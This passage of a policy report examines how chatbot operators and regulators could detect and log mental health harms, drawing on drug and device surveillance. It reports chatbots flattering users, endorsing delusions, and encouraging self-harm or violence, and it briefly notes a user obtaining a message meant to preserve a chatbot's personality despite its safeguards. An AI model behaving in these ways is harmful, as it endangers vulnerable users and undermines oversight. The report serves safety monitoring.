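This comparison doesn't account for causes that change over time, such as a bereavement or a new drug. Mania is a particular problem because heavy chatbot use can be an early symptom of it, so researchers would have to measure use before the first symptom rather than before the hospital admission. For suicide, researchers could compare the last weeks only with earlier ones, because there are no later months.

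The operator would need to provide the dates and hours of use for each account, in a form that a health service could match to its own records. A monthly total would be useless. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* recommends collecting such data prospectively, by following young users and measuring their chatbot use and suicidal thoughts often enough to capture changes within each person.

### Comparing the mix of reports

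Drug regulators often don't know how many people take a drug or how many of its harms go unreported. Disproportionality analysis avoids both problems by comparing the share of reports that concern a particular harm for one product with the share for another. If a third of the reports about one drug concern depression, compared with a twentieth of the reports about a similar drug, the first drug deserves a closer look.

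Moore, Furberg and colleagues (2011), in *Suicidal Behavior and Depression in Smoking Cessation Treatments*, applied the method to varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. They took serious American reports from the FDA's database between 1998 and September 2010 and compared varenicline with nicotine replacement products:

| | Suicidal behaviour, self-injury or depression | All other serious reports |
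|---|---|---|
| Varenicline | 2,925 | 6,650 |
| Nicotine replacement | 95 | 1,822 |

The odds ratio compares the two rows:

(2,925 / 6,650) / (95 / 1,822) = 8.4

The 95% confidence interval was 6.8 to 10.4, so chance was a very unlikely explanation. Moore and colleagues also looked for other explanations. The ratio stayed similar when they excluded people taking another drug with a suicide warning. Reports of headache and pain, which they had no reason to link to any of the drugs, did not differ significantly between the smoking treatments.

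A comparison with antibiotics showed how much the results depend on the choice of comparator. Varenicline had an odds ratio of 36.6 against antibiotics, but even nicotine replacement had one of 4.3, perhaps because people trying to stop smoking differ from people with an infection. Moore and colleagues concluded that varenicline was unsuitable as a first choice for people who want to quit.

None of these checks could rule out the effect of publicity. By 2010, varenicline carried a prominent warning about psychiatric side effects. A doctor who had read it would be more likely to report a depressed patient on varenicline than one on a nicotine patch. Reports about chatbots have the same weakness, because most people who write to an operator about delusions will have read about "AI psychosis".

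Chatbots also lack a good equivalent of the right-hand column. Drugs cause rashes, nausea and falls, and reports of these help show whether psychiatric reports are unusually common, but nearly every health report about a chatbot will be psychological. If an update made users both more deluded and more dependent, reports of each might rise together without changing their shares of the total.

The method would work better for comparing two chatbots, or two versions of one, on a specific harm. For instance, delusions might make up 40% of the serious reports about one model and 15% of those about its successor. Operators would have to classify events the same way and include the model version in every report.

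### The trial that followed the varenicline reports

The FDA had received case reports of serious changes in mood and behaviour in people taking varenicline, a smoking treatment. In 2009 it required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, and told the manufacturers of varenicline and bupropion, another smoking treatment, to run a large trial (FDA, 2016). The trial, called EAGLES, enrolled 8,144 smokers in 16 countries, about half of whom had a psychiatric disorder. They were randomly assigned to take varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo for 12 weeks, then followed for another 12. Neither the patients nor the staff knew who was taking which treatment.

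Trained interviewers asked about psychiatric symptoms at clinic visits, so the results didn't depend on whether anyone thought to send in a report. The FDA's review gives the share of patients who had a clinically significant psychiatric event:

| | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric disorder | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Psychiatric disorder | 12.2% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 9.5% |

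The trial's published analysis found no statistically significant increase for any of the treatments, and the FDA removed varenicline's boxed warning in December 2016. Nearly one in ten patients with a psychiatric disorder had a significant psychiatric event on placebo. This background rate matters because many of their doctors might have blamed varenicline if the patients had been taking it.

The result was weaker for people with a psychiatric disorder. The FDA said the risk was "still present", especially for people with a current or past mental illness. Beard, Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events*, reanalysed the trial to distinguish evidence of no increase from a lack of evidence. Some of them worked for Pfizer, which makes varenicline. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an increase with how well they fit no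 increase. A value below 1/3 counts as evidence against an increase. For varenicline, the factor was 0.08 in smokers without a psychiatric disorder, but an inconclusive 0.52 in those with one.

EAGLES provided even less evidence about suicide. The trial excluded smokers whom the investigators considered at high risk of suicidal behaviour. It followed 2,016 varenicline patients for 24 weeks, or about 930 years of observation in total. At 9 deaths per 100,000 a year, the expected number of suicides was 0.08, so even a fivefold increase would probably have produced none. *Nicotine receptor partial agonists for smoking cessation*, a Cochrane review, pooled two studies that compared suicidal thoughts on varenicline and on nicotine replacement. The estimate was five times the risk, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 28.77, which is compatible with anything from a slight reduction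 to a very large increase.

The reports were misleading about how much varenicline increased psychiatric risk. An odds ratio of 8.4 in a database of reports is hard to reconcile with a difference of one to three percentage points in a trial. The warning may have discouraged some smokers from taking a drug that worked. Among smokers without a psychiatric disorder, 25% of those on varenicline stayed off cigarettes from week 9 to week 24, against 11% on placebo.

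But the FDA required the trial because of the reports. If it had dismissed them as anecdotes, nobody would have had good evidence either way. The antidepressant warning also began with hints in messy data, and in that case the trials did show an increase in suicidal thoughts and behaviour. An operator or regulator can't tell from the reports alone which kind of case it has.

Varenicline carried its warning for seven years. The FDA took about two and a half years to answer a similar question about GLP-1 drugs, which people take for diabetes and weight loss. It began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in July 2023, and in January 2026 it asked companies to remove the suicide warning from three weight-loss products. It had pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour (FDA, 2026). It had also used insurance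 records to compare 2.2 million people with diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or another type of diabetes drug, and found no increase in self-harm with GLP-1 drugs.

The agency could do this quickly because the same insurance records show who received a drug and who needed treatment for self-harm. For chatbots, operators have the usage records, hospitals have the admission records, and nobody routinely links them. If someone did, it would be worth copying the comparison with diabetes patients on another drug by comparing users of two similar chatbots, who probably resemble each other more than either group resembles people who never use one.

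### Evidence from Danish psychiatric records

The Danish search of psychiatric records is one of the few chatbot studies that began with a defined group of patients. It covered 53,974 patients seen between September 2022 and June 2025 and found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots, in the records of 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and judged that those on 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use. These included 11 patients with delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five with eating disorders. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness.

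Thirty-eight patients are 0.07% of the total, but this isn't the rate of harm among psychiatric patients. Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so the true number of patients with such problems could be far higher. It's also unclear how many of the 38 would have been just as ill without a chatbot, because the study had no comparison group and the researchers didn't know how many of the other patients used chatbots.

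The number of notes rose over time. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, attributes part of the rise to growing awareness among staff but still expects that many cases have gone undetected. The study therefore shows that psychiatrists are encountering such cases, but it provides little evidence of how often or why.

The dates in the Human Line Project accounts are similarly hard to interpret. Morrin and colleagues had onset dates for 86 accounts, most of them between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI had acknowledged that an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, or too eager to agree with users, and had also let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations. The timing is consistent with these changes causing harm, but Morrin and colleagues note that it is also consistent with growth in the number of users. Recall could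 also explain part of the pattern, because the survey opened in August 2025, when events from that spring and summer were fresh in people's minds.

### Trials and cohorts of chatbot users

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the randomized trials described here. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal ones or anything they liked.

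People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned a duration, so lonely people may simply have talked longer. Everybody in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Loneliness fell slightly overall, which Fang and colleagues acknowledge could be due to holidays or the season.

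The randomized comparison between voice and text is better evidence, but adjusting for time spent complicates it. Voice users were less emotionally dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. Voice itself led people to talk longer, though, about six minutes a day with the engaging voice against just over four with text, so the adjustment removes part of whatever effect the voice had.

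Two smaller trials did include people who weren't using a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people were asked either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for three weeks. It found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. In another three-week trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, both a therapy chatbot and ChatGPT reduced depressive symptoms compared with no intervention. These results are reason to doubt that chatbots harm the average user in the short term, but they are not evidence about someone who talks to one every night for months.

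*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for longer. It surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. How intensively people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct link with their later well-being. There was a small indirect link, because intensive users tended to remain so, and those who did reported lower well-being. One standard deviation more use at the start went with an indirect decrease of 0.03 standard deviations in well-being a year later.

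Zhang and colleagues also found that people who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people, and that this accounted for much of the link between engagement and lower well-being. All three measurements came from the same survey, so the order of events is unknown. Someone who became unhappy might have withdrawn from friends and then turned to a chatbot. The 743 people who never answered the second survey are a bigger problem for judging severe harm, because they would include anyone who had died or was in hospital.

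None of these studies was large enough to detect a change in suicide. At the global background rate, this is how many deaths researchers could expect among the participants if chatbots had no effect:

| Study | Participants | Duration | Person-years | Expected suicides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion or word games | 183 | 21 days | 11 | 0.001 |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | 75 | 0.007 |
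| Zhang and colleagues | 439 | 12 months | 439 | 0.04 |
| EAGLES, for comparison | 8,058 | 24 weeks | 3,700 | 0.3 |

To have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the suicide rate, from 9 to 18 per 100,000 a year, a trial would need to follow about 260,000 people in each of two groups for a year. First psychotic episodes and hospital admissions are more common than suicides, so a trial that counted those could be smaller, but a thousand people followed for four weeks would still be far too few. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds "no clear evidence" that chatbots cause any particular mental health issue, but this is not reassuring when trials are too small to detect such harms. The report also notes a lack of systematic studies.

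Operators are the only organisations that could easily assemble groups of that size. When a company releases a new model gradually, it could choose at random which users get it first, then compare the two groups for a few weeks or months. Random choice would make the groups alike in sex, country and earlier illness, which no survey of volunteers can guarantee. The company would have to record which version each user had and when, and a health authority would have to match the accounts to hospital and death records. Without that match, the company could compare only users' conversations, which would miss people who became too ill to write.

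## Deciding what counts as a near miss

The earlier decisions all began with a person who had become ill. But an operator may also find a conversation in which its chatbot gave a suicidal user a dangerous answer, with no sign of what the user did next. Ignoring the conversation would waste a warning, because the next person who gets that answer may act on it. But calling it a near miss assumes that this user was not harmed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and identifies seven design choices, including how far a risk must have turned into harm before anyone reports it.

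### What has to go wrong

The University of Leeds' *Definitions* describes a near miss in workplace safety as an unplanned event that causes no injury, damage or ill health but "could do so". A brick that lands beside a worker is a near miss, while a loose brick that hasn't fallen is an "undesired circumstance", which Leeds lists separately. The international standard ISO 45001 also limits near misses to events that happened and harmed nobody, according to OSHwiki, a workplace safety encyclopedia, though some researchers include unsafe acts and conditions. Under the Leeds distinction, a chatbot's unsafe reply to a real user is a near miss if it harms nobody, while a model that would give that reply to a certain message, but hasn't yet, is an undesired circumstance.

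American device law uses the word "malfunction" instead. FDA guidance defines this as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications, which include every claim on its label, or otherwise to perform as intended. The manufacturer must report a malfunction if a repeat of it would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to play a part in such harm. The FDA counts any chance that is "not remote" as likely. It also presumes that a malfunction that has happened once will happen again, so a manufacturer can't dismiss the fault as a one-off.

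The phrase "as intended" is hard to apply to chatbots. A glucose monitor has a stated accuracy, but no specification describes how a general-purpose assistant should discuss a divorce. If a companion chatbot flatters people because its operator designed it to, it hasn't malfunctioned. The nearest thing to a specification is a "model spec", a company's document on how its models should behave. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* notes that many of these now include instructions to discourage self-harm and direct people to crisis services run by humans. A chatbot that breaks such a rule has failed to perform as intended. Unfortunately, an operator could then lower its count of malfunctions by committing to less in its model spec.

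The British rules cover more kinds of failure. Under *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2024), an incident can be a malfunction, a harmful side effect, or a design or instructions that prevent safe use. A chatbot design that leads it to flatter users could therefore qualify. The incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead to" a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. The MHRA says "might have led" means that the incident could have had such a result under different circumstances.

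Without a limit, this test would cover far too much. A gloomy passage that a chatbot writes for a crime novelist might have been dangerous if a suicidal teenager had asked for it. A reviewer should therefore keep the user and the conversation as they were, and ask only what could have happened if the user had acted on the reply.

The two countries also differ on user error. The FDA doesn't require a report if user error was the only problem and no death or serious injury resulted. The MHRA requires one whenever the event meets its criteria, even if nobody's health deteriorated, and expects the manufacturer to consider whether a better design or clearer instructions would have helped. The British approach suits chatbots better because it can be hard to tell a user's mistake from a fault in the product. For example, one user in the chat log study asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve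 its personality despite its safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into several conversations.

The widest of the four definitions comes from the OECD. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI hazard as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Incidents include harm to health, including mental health. Hazards include near misses, but also elements of a model's design or training, even if nobody has used the model yet. Any chatbot that talks to distressed people could plausibly harm one of them, so this definition is too broad for deciding what an operator must report. Perset and Aranda leave each country to choose which hazards to cover, and offer a narrower category, serious hazards, for those that could lead to death or serious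 harm.

Whether a case counts as a hazard or an incident also depends on what people happen to know about it. The OECD's public monitor has an entry titled *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Therapy Cause Harm to Patients in California*. According to its software-written summary, chatbots have harmed patients. But according to the software's explanation further down the page, there is no direct evidence of harm, and the case is classified as a hazard.

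In *What is an Adverse Incident Report?*, the online therapy company Talkspace uses the single term "adverse incident" both for events that caused harm and for events that only might have. That works reasonably well for a therapist, who can ask the client at the next appointment what happened.

### When nobody knows what happened to the user

A near miss is harder for a chatbot operator to identify than for a foreman, who can see that a falling brick missed. The operator often sees only the user's last message. If someone in crisis gets a dangerous reply and never writes again, they may have gone to bed, deleted the app, gone to hospital or died, and the operator's records look the same in each case.

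If operators could count cases with unknown outcomes as near misses, those that knew least about what happened to their users would appear the safest. Suppose reviewers find 1,000 unsafe replies and learn what happened to 50 of the users, 10 of whom came to harm. If the operator files the other 950 cases as near misses, it will report harm in 1% of cases. The share is 20% among users whose outcome is known, but that could be too high if relatives are more likely to write when something terrible has happened. The true share could be anywhere from 1%, if none of the other 950 users were harmed, to 96%, if all of them were.

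Device rules handle uncertainty about harm better than the workplace definition of a near miss does. Under the FDA rule, a malfunction can be reportable whether or not it hurt anyone. The manufacturer must make a good faith effort to find out what happened to the patient, which should include at least one written request for information. If it later learns that the patient died, it must change the report from a malfunction to a death. The MHRA tells manufacturers to report an event by the deadline even if they are unsure whether it meets the criteria, and to correct the record later.

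Following up is harder for a chatbot operator than for a company that can telephone a hospital. An abusive partner might read an email about a suicidal conversation. A message from the company could also reinforce a delusion, and three of the 19 users in the chat log study felt that someone was watching them. The operator could ask once, inside the app, whether the user is safe, but many people won't answer, and the operator still won't know what their silence means.

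Operators therefore need a third class, alongside adverse events and near misses, for unsafe responses with unknown outcomes. A conversation would belong in it if all of these applied:

- A real user received the response.
- The response broke a written safety rule and could plausibly have contributed to a reportable harm if the user had acted on it.
- The operator doesn't know whether the user came to harm.

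An entry would become an adverse event if the operator learned of harm. It would become a near miss only if the user, a relative or a clinician confirmed that the user was unharmed, not merely because time had passed. Later messages from the user are weaker evidence. A woman who was suicidal on Monday and asks for a recipe on Thursday is alive, but she may have been in hospital on Tuesday. For delusions, continued use is even weaker evidence, because talking to the chatbot may be part of the illness.

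Nearly everything will probably end up in the third class, but that would accurately reflect how little operators know. A more serious problem is that an operator could prefer not to learn what happened to a user, since an unknown outcome looks better than a death. A regulator could discourage this by requiring operators to publish the share of unsafe responses for which they learned the outcome.

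Reviewers will also disagree about which responses are unsafe. In the chat log study, agreement between human raters varied considerably by label, and kappa was only 0.45 for whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. The written safety rule should therefore describe specific responses, such as encouraging someone to kill themselves or telling them to stop taking prescribed medication, rather than use general terms like "manipulative".

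### Six conversations

These invented examples show where the definitions disagree:

1. **Answered well:** A user writes that they want to die. The chatbot responds kindly, encourages them to contact someone they trust and gives them a crisis line.
2. **Answered badly, user safe:** The chatbot tells a suicidal user that their family would be better off without them. The next morning the user writes that they called a friend, who stayed all night, and that they are unhurt.
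3. **Answered badly, then silence:** Another user gets the same reply and never writes again.
4. **Delusion endorsed for weeks:** A chatbot agrees every night for six weeks that it is conscious and has chosen a woman to reveal this. Nobody else has contacted the operator.
5. **Found in testing:** A tester posing as a suicidal user gets a dangerous reply from a model that is already on the market. The operator knows of no real user who received it.
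6. **Stopped by a relative:** A chatbot encourages a teenager to keep his suicidal plans secret. His mother sees the messages and stays with him, and he is unhurt.

The verdicts under the American and British rules assume that the chatbot is a medical device, which most are not.

| Conversation | Workplace near miss | US malfunction rule | British "might have led" test | OECD hazard | Proposed log |
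|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answered well | No | No | No | No | No entry |
| 2. Answered badly, user safe | Yes | Reportable | Reportable | Yes | Near miss |
| 3. Answered badly, then silence | Can't tell | Reportable | Reportable | Yes, or an incident if harm followed | Unknown outcome |
| 4. Delusion endorsed for weeks | Can't tell | Doubtful | Probably reportable | Yes, or an incident if she is ill | Unknown outcome |
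| 5. Found in testing | No | Probably reportable | Reportable | Yes | Separate file of test results |
| 6. Stopped by a relative | Yes | Reportable | Reportable | Yes | Near miss |

The second and third users received the same reply, so both cases reveal the same fault. An engineer fixing the chatbot should treat them alike. The cases need separate classes only because someone will eventually use the log to estimate how often unsafe replies lead to harm.

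The fourth conversation is with the woman from the earlier example, before her brother wrote to the operator. His letter would turn the entry into an adverse event. The conversation fits the workplace definition badly because each reply might look only slightly odd by itself, so there may be no single event to report. The OECD's phrase "series of events" handles this best. The American classification is doubtful because a delusion rarely meets the FDA's definition of a serious injury, while the British definition of serious deterioration includes any hospital admission.

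The fifth would be reportable in Britain because the MHRA treats a security flaw as a reportable incident if it could seriously damage someone's health, even if it has not yet harmed any user. American manufacturers must consider information from any source, and the Code of Federal Regulations expressly includes an importer's own research and testing. Both countries' rules apply only to products on the market. If the tester had found the same reply in an unreleased model, only the OECD's definition would cover it.

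Test results need a separate file because an operator that tested its chatbot thoroughly would otherwise seem to have more failures than one that hardly tested. But once a tester has found a dangerous reply in a released model, the operator should search its real conversations for similar replies and add any it finds to the main log.

Both device regulators would disregard the mother's intervention in the sixth conversation. The MHRA gives the example of a glucose monitor that fails to warn its user, who feels unwell and treats himself in time. The manufacturer must still report the failure because it could seriously harm the next user if he didn't act. Similarly, the chatbot was just as dangerous whether the boy's mother was awake or asleep. If doctors had admitted him to hospital, the operator would record an adverse event instead of a near miss.

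### One faulty update and millions of users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and acknowledged that the model had also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI had not intended this behaviour, so it would fit the FDA's definition of a malfunction if ChatGPT were a medical device.

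Logging this failure once per conversation would make other failures hard to find. Suppose that 100 million people used the updated model and 1% of them received a reply that was unsafe for them. The operator would have a million entries with the same cause, and could easily miss a hundred entries with a different one. But if the operator made a single entry without recording how many people were affected, a failure that reached a million people would count the same as one bad reply to one person.

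British device law has a way to record both the failure and its scale. Before a manufacturer corrects a safety problem in devices already in use, it must normally send the regulator a report that includes the number of devices and the estimated number of users affected. Once it knows the cause of a group of similar serious incidents, it can agree with the regulator to send periodic summaries instead of individual reports.

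An operator should likewise make one entry for a faulty update. The entry should include the model version, the dates, the cause, the number of people who used the model and an estimate of how many received unsafe replies. If the operator learns that someone became ill or died, it should make a separate entry for that person, with a reference to the update.

The update was therefore one failure, and its entry belongs in the class for unknown outcomes. It was not a near miss, because nobody knows that all of its users were unharmed. Withdrawing the update prevented further exposure but did not show whether earlier users had been harmed.

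A log that recorded only the update would also miss the flattery before and after it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. The conversations covered far more than those few days in April. Most were with GPT-4o, but GPT-5 was still sycophantic.

The MHRA uses trend reports for problems that are always present to some degree. A manufacturer sets a threshold based on the number and severity of incidents it expects, and must report a significant increase. A chatbot operator could measure how often each version of its model endorses a delusion in the same set of test conversations, and report any version that does so significantly more often than the previous one. This method misses a model that has always been dangerous, because its rate does not increase.

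### Why most flags are false alarms

Users rarely report a reply that did them no obvious harm, so operators have to search for near misses with software. Suppose that 0.15% of users talk about suicidal plans in a given week, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. The software flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Out of 100,000 users, 150 have such conversations and 99,850 don't, which gives

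150 × 0.90 = 135 correct flags

99,850 × 0.01 ≈ 999 false flags

135 / (135 + 999) ≈ 0.12

Only about one flag in eight is correct. Catching every suicidal user would raise that share only to 13%, while increasing the specificity from 99% to 99.9% would raise it to 57%.

With a billion users, the original software would produce about 11.3 million flags a week. If each reviewer could read 500 flagged conversations a week, the operator would need nearly 23,000 reviewers.

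A correct flag identifies a person in crisis, but the chatbot may have answered that person well. If one in ten of the 135 suicidal users received an unsafe reply, reviewers would find about 14 unsafe replies among 1,134 flags. An operator looking for near misses should therefore have the software assess the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages.

In the chat log study, which used real conversations, a language model flagged 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts, and two researchers who read them all confirmed 69, or 85%. They confirmed 82 of the 133 messages flagged for violent thoughts, or 62%. Both rates are much higher than one in eight, partly because the researchers chose a strict cutoff that reduced false alarms at the risk of missing more real cases. Checking the flagged messages can't show how many real cases the software missed, perhaps because a user used a euphemism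 for suicide.

The same software would probably do worse on ordinary users, because the 19 people in the study were far more troubled than most. A phrase that usually signals danger in their conversations might usually come from song lyrics or role-play in other people's. The researchers recommend using the software only to produce broad statistics or to select messages for people to read.

### What a count of crisis referrals measures

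California's annual figures record a safeguard working, by counting how often an operator referred users to crisis services. Of the six invented conversations, only the one the chatbot answered well is certain to appear in them. An unsafe reply adds to the count only if the chatbot also gave a referral.

Suppose two chatbots each have 1,000 users in crisis. The first refers 900 of them and misses 100, while the second refers 400 and misses 600. The first chatbot misses fewer users, but its operator reports more than twice as many referrals, so a reader might think it is more dangerous. A third operator could report 20,000 referrals because its chatbot gives out a crisis line whenever someone mentions feeling sad.

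Changes in referrals over time are just as ambiguous. If referrals double, the operator may have gained users, more users may be in crisis, or the software may have become better at recognising a crisis or quicker to react. If referrals fall by half, users may be doing better or the safeguard may be broken.

A referral also doesn't show that the user got help. Many people in the chat log study went through repeated crises while messaging a chatbot. The researchers take this as a sign that phone numbers may not work for everyone, and they suggest that crisis responders could review flagged conversations and join the chat.

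The referral count is easy to produce and reveals almost nothing about any individual. If an operator with millions of users reported zero referrals, that would be a good reason to inspect its safeguards. The count would be more useful if operators also reported how many people they had referred more than once and how often a referral came with an otherwise unsafe reply.

The most important missing figure is the number of users in crisis whom the software failed to flag. To estimate it, reviewers have to read unflagged conversations. In the screening example, the software missed 15 people among nearly 99,000 unflagged users, or about one in 6,600. Reviewers would have to read the conversations of roughly 66,000 of these users, chosen at random, to find ten such cases. They could find cases faster by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the software's cutoff, but they would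 miss people whose conversations scored far below it.

### Sharing borderline events

In the chat log study, when users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. These figures come from a few dozen messages by a small group of people, so they can't be used to estimate how often chatbots respond this way in general.

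The researchers want companies to share anonymised data through secure repositories, including data on borderline events, where use looked worrying but nobody reported harm. The best argument for this is a gap in their own evidence. All 19 users in their study reported psychological harm, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. All 19 also expressed affection for the chatbot and treated it as sentient. Without conversations from people who did the same things and stayed well, nobody can tell whether affection for a chatbot, for example, predicts delusions or is common among heavy users.

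Borderline events involve both people who stayed well and people who came to harm without anyone reporting it. If researchers treated them all as healthy, they would underestimate the risk. Before sharing any data, operators should therefore mark which outcomes they know.

Researchers could work from a random sample of borderline events, which answers the objection that a large operator could have millions of them a year. A few thousand from each model version would let researchers compare versions and look for patterns, provided that the operator did not choose the conversations itself.

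Privacy is a harder problem. A device manufacturer can replace a patient's name with a code and still give the FDA the person's age, sex and weight. But the details in a long chatbot conversation, such as a job, a town and a brother's illness, may identify the user even with every name removed. The researchers removed identifying details from their logs and still decided not to release the full logs. Their participants, or relatives acting for them, had also chosen to share the conversations, whereas a user with a borderline conversation may not know that the operator flagged it.

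Operators could share only labels and counts, and let approved researchers read a sample of the conversations on the operator's computers. The researchers would need to read some conversations because the labels may be wrong. In the study, software and human raters hardly agreed on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities (kappa = 0.08).

Some users might stop confiding in a chatbot if they knew strangers could read what they wrote, and a few of them may have nobody else to tell. Asking for consent first would respect their wishes, but people who agree to share conversations about suicide or delusions probably differ from those who refuse.

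## Collecting, routing and counting reports

An operator can search its own conversations for unsafe replies, but it usually learns that a user became ill only if somebody reports it. Au Yeung and colleagues describe knowledge of these cases as fragmented. Clinicians see the patients but not how the model works, developers see the conversations but lack clinical training, and regulators can force companies to act but receive almost no information.

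| Reporter | What they see | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| User | The conversations, and what they felt and did | Their own loss of insight |
| Relative or friend | Lost sleep, withdrawal, strange beliefs | Most of the conversations |
| Clinician | The illness, other causes, treatment and recovery | Chatbot use they never ask about, and people who avoid doctors |
| Operator | Every message, the model version, the hours of use | What happened after the user closed the app |
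| Court or coroner | Logs and medical records that others can withhold | Cases that nobody brings to them, and anything recent |

Users and clinicians disagree about which harms deserve a report. *Digital Mental Health Technology* (Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad, 2025), based on research for Britain's device regulator, found that people thought it would be very hard to recognise harm from a mental health app in themselves and expected clinicians to be better at it. But in discussing Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which anyone can report a suspected harm from a medicine or device, *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment* (Taher, Bhanushali and colleagues, 2024) cites a review in which patients were more likely than health professionals to report psychiatric reactions. One suggested reason is that professionals give such reactions less weight. A system that accepted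 only clinicians' reports would get better diagnoses but could miss many of the harms it was set up to find.

### Three routes for reports

A death, a suicide attempt or a hospital admission needs its own report within days, because the operator may soon replace the model or delete the conversations. British device makers have at most 15 days to report, and MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* tells them not to wait for complete information. It advises them to report if in doubt.

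Lesser harms can go into a periodic summary. If a man needs a course of therapy after months of compulsive chatbot use, an authority doesn't have to know that week. The British periodic summary has a convenient format, with one line per event in a spreadsheet and a separate analysis of all the events. But Britain uses it only for groups of similar serious incidents, so a chatbot rule would have to extend it to lesser harms.

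For chatbots, the summary should also include the number of users. *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* requires this of the makers of most devices above the lowest risk classes, who must regularly estimate how many people use the device, describe those people and, where practicable, say how often they use it.

A trend report covers a change that no single case would reveal. British manufacturers must send one for a significant increase, even if none of the incidents was serious enough to report individually. The law doesn't specify how large a significant increase is, so each manufacturer chooses a statistical method in advance.

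Here is how a trigger could work, with invented figures. An assistant with 10 million users normally brings in 20 reports of new delusions a month. If the reports are independent, the standard deviation is √20, or about 4.5. The operator sets its trigger three standard deviations above the expected number:

20 + 3 × √20 ≈ 33.4

The operator must therefore send a trend report if it receives 34 or more in a month. Chance alone would produce that many about once in 370 months. If the true rate doubled, the operator would have about an 85% chance of noticing it in the first month. If the rate rose by half, the chance would be about 25%, so a smaller increase might take several months to detect.

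The trigger should change with the number of users. At 15 million users, the operator would expect 30 reports and the trigger would be 47. But the operator shouldn't recalculate the expected rate from its latest reports, because a slow rise in the rate could then continue for years without looking unusual.

An operator that tracked 50 combinations of harm and model version this way would get a false alarm about every seven months. This is tolerable because a trend report only starts an investigation. British manufacturers must then look for the cause and send a final report. If the operator finds that a television programme about "AI psychosis" caused the rise in reports, it can say so.

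The British rule's weakness is that the manufacturer chooses the method and has to report an increase only if it thinks the increase could significantly change the balance of risk and benefit. A chatbot regulator should approve the reporting trigger before the operator sees any figures.

The MHRA also expects manufacturers to include an incident in a trend report even if they have already reported it individually. This makes the trend complete, but anyone who adds up the two kinds of report will count some people twice. Every report about the same event therefore needs the same reference number.

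### Why so many harms go unreported

The MHRA cites a figure of 26% for reporting in digital mental health research. It comes from *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, in which Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues examined 23 completed trials. The figure counts only the six trials that reported in their main results that adverse events had occurred. Another seven reported that none had. The gap in reporting is the other ten trials (43%), of which eight didn't say in their main results whether there had been any adverse events and two called adverse events "not applicable".

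In trials that reported no adverse events, Gómez Bergin and colleagues found that some participants had dropped out for reasons that were, or were related to, adverse events, including serious ones. Closing a chatbot account is equivalent to dropping out, so an operator should ask people who leave whether the chatbot harmed them.

A larger review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024), similarly found that only 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps reported adverse events.

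British researchers have since written guidance for such trials, covering oversight, definitions, monitoring, transparency, unexpected events and the quality of reporting. *Identifying, Monitoring, and Reporting Adverse Events in Digital Mental Health* (Gomez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a minimum standard for researchers and developers in the UK. Thirteen people attended the workshop that produced the first draft and twelve responded to the consultation, so the consensus is modest. The guidance is also written for digital mental health products, and most people who confide in a general-purpose assistant are not using one.

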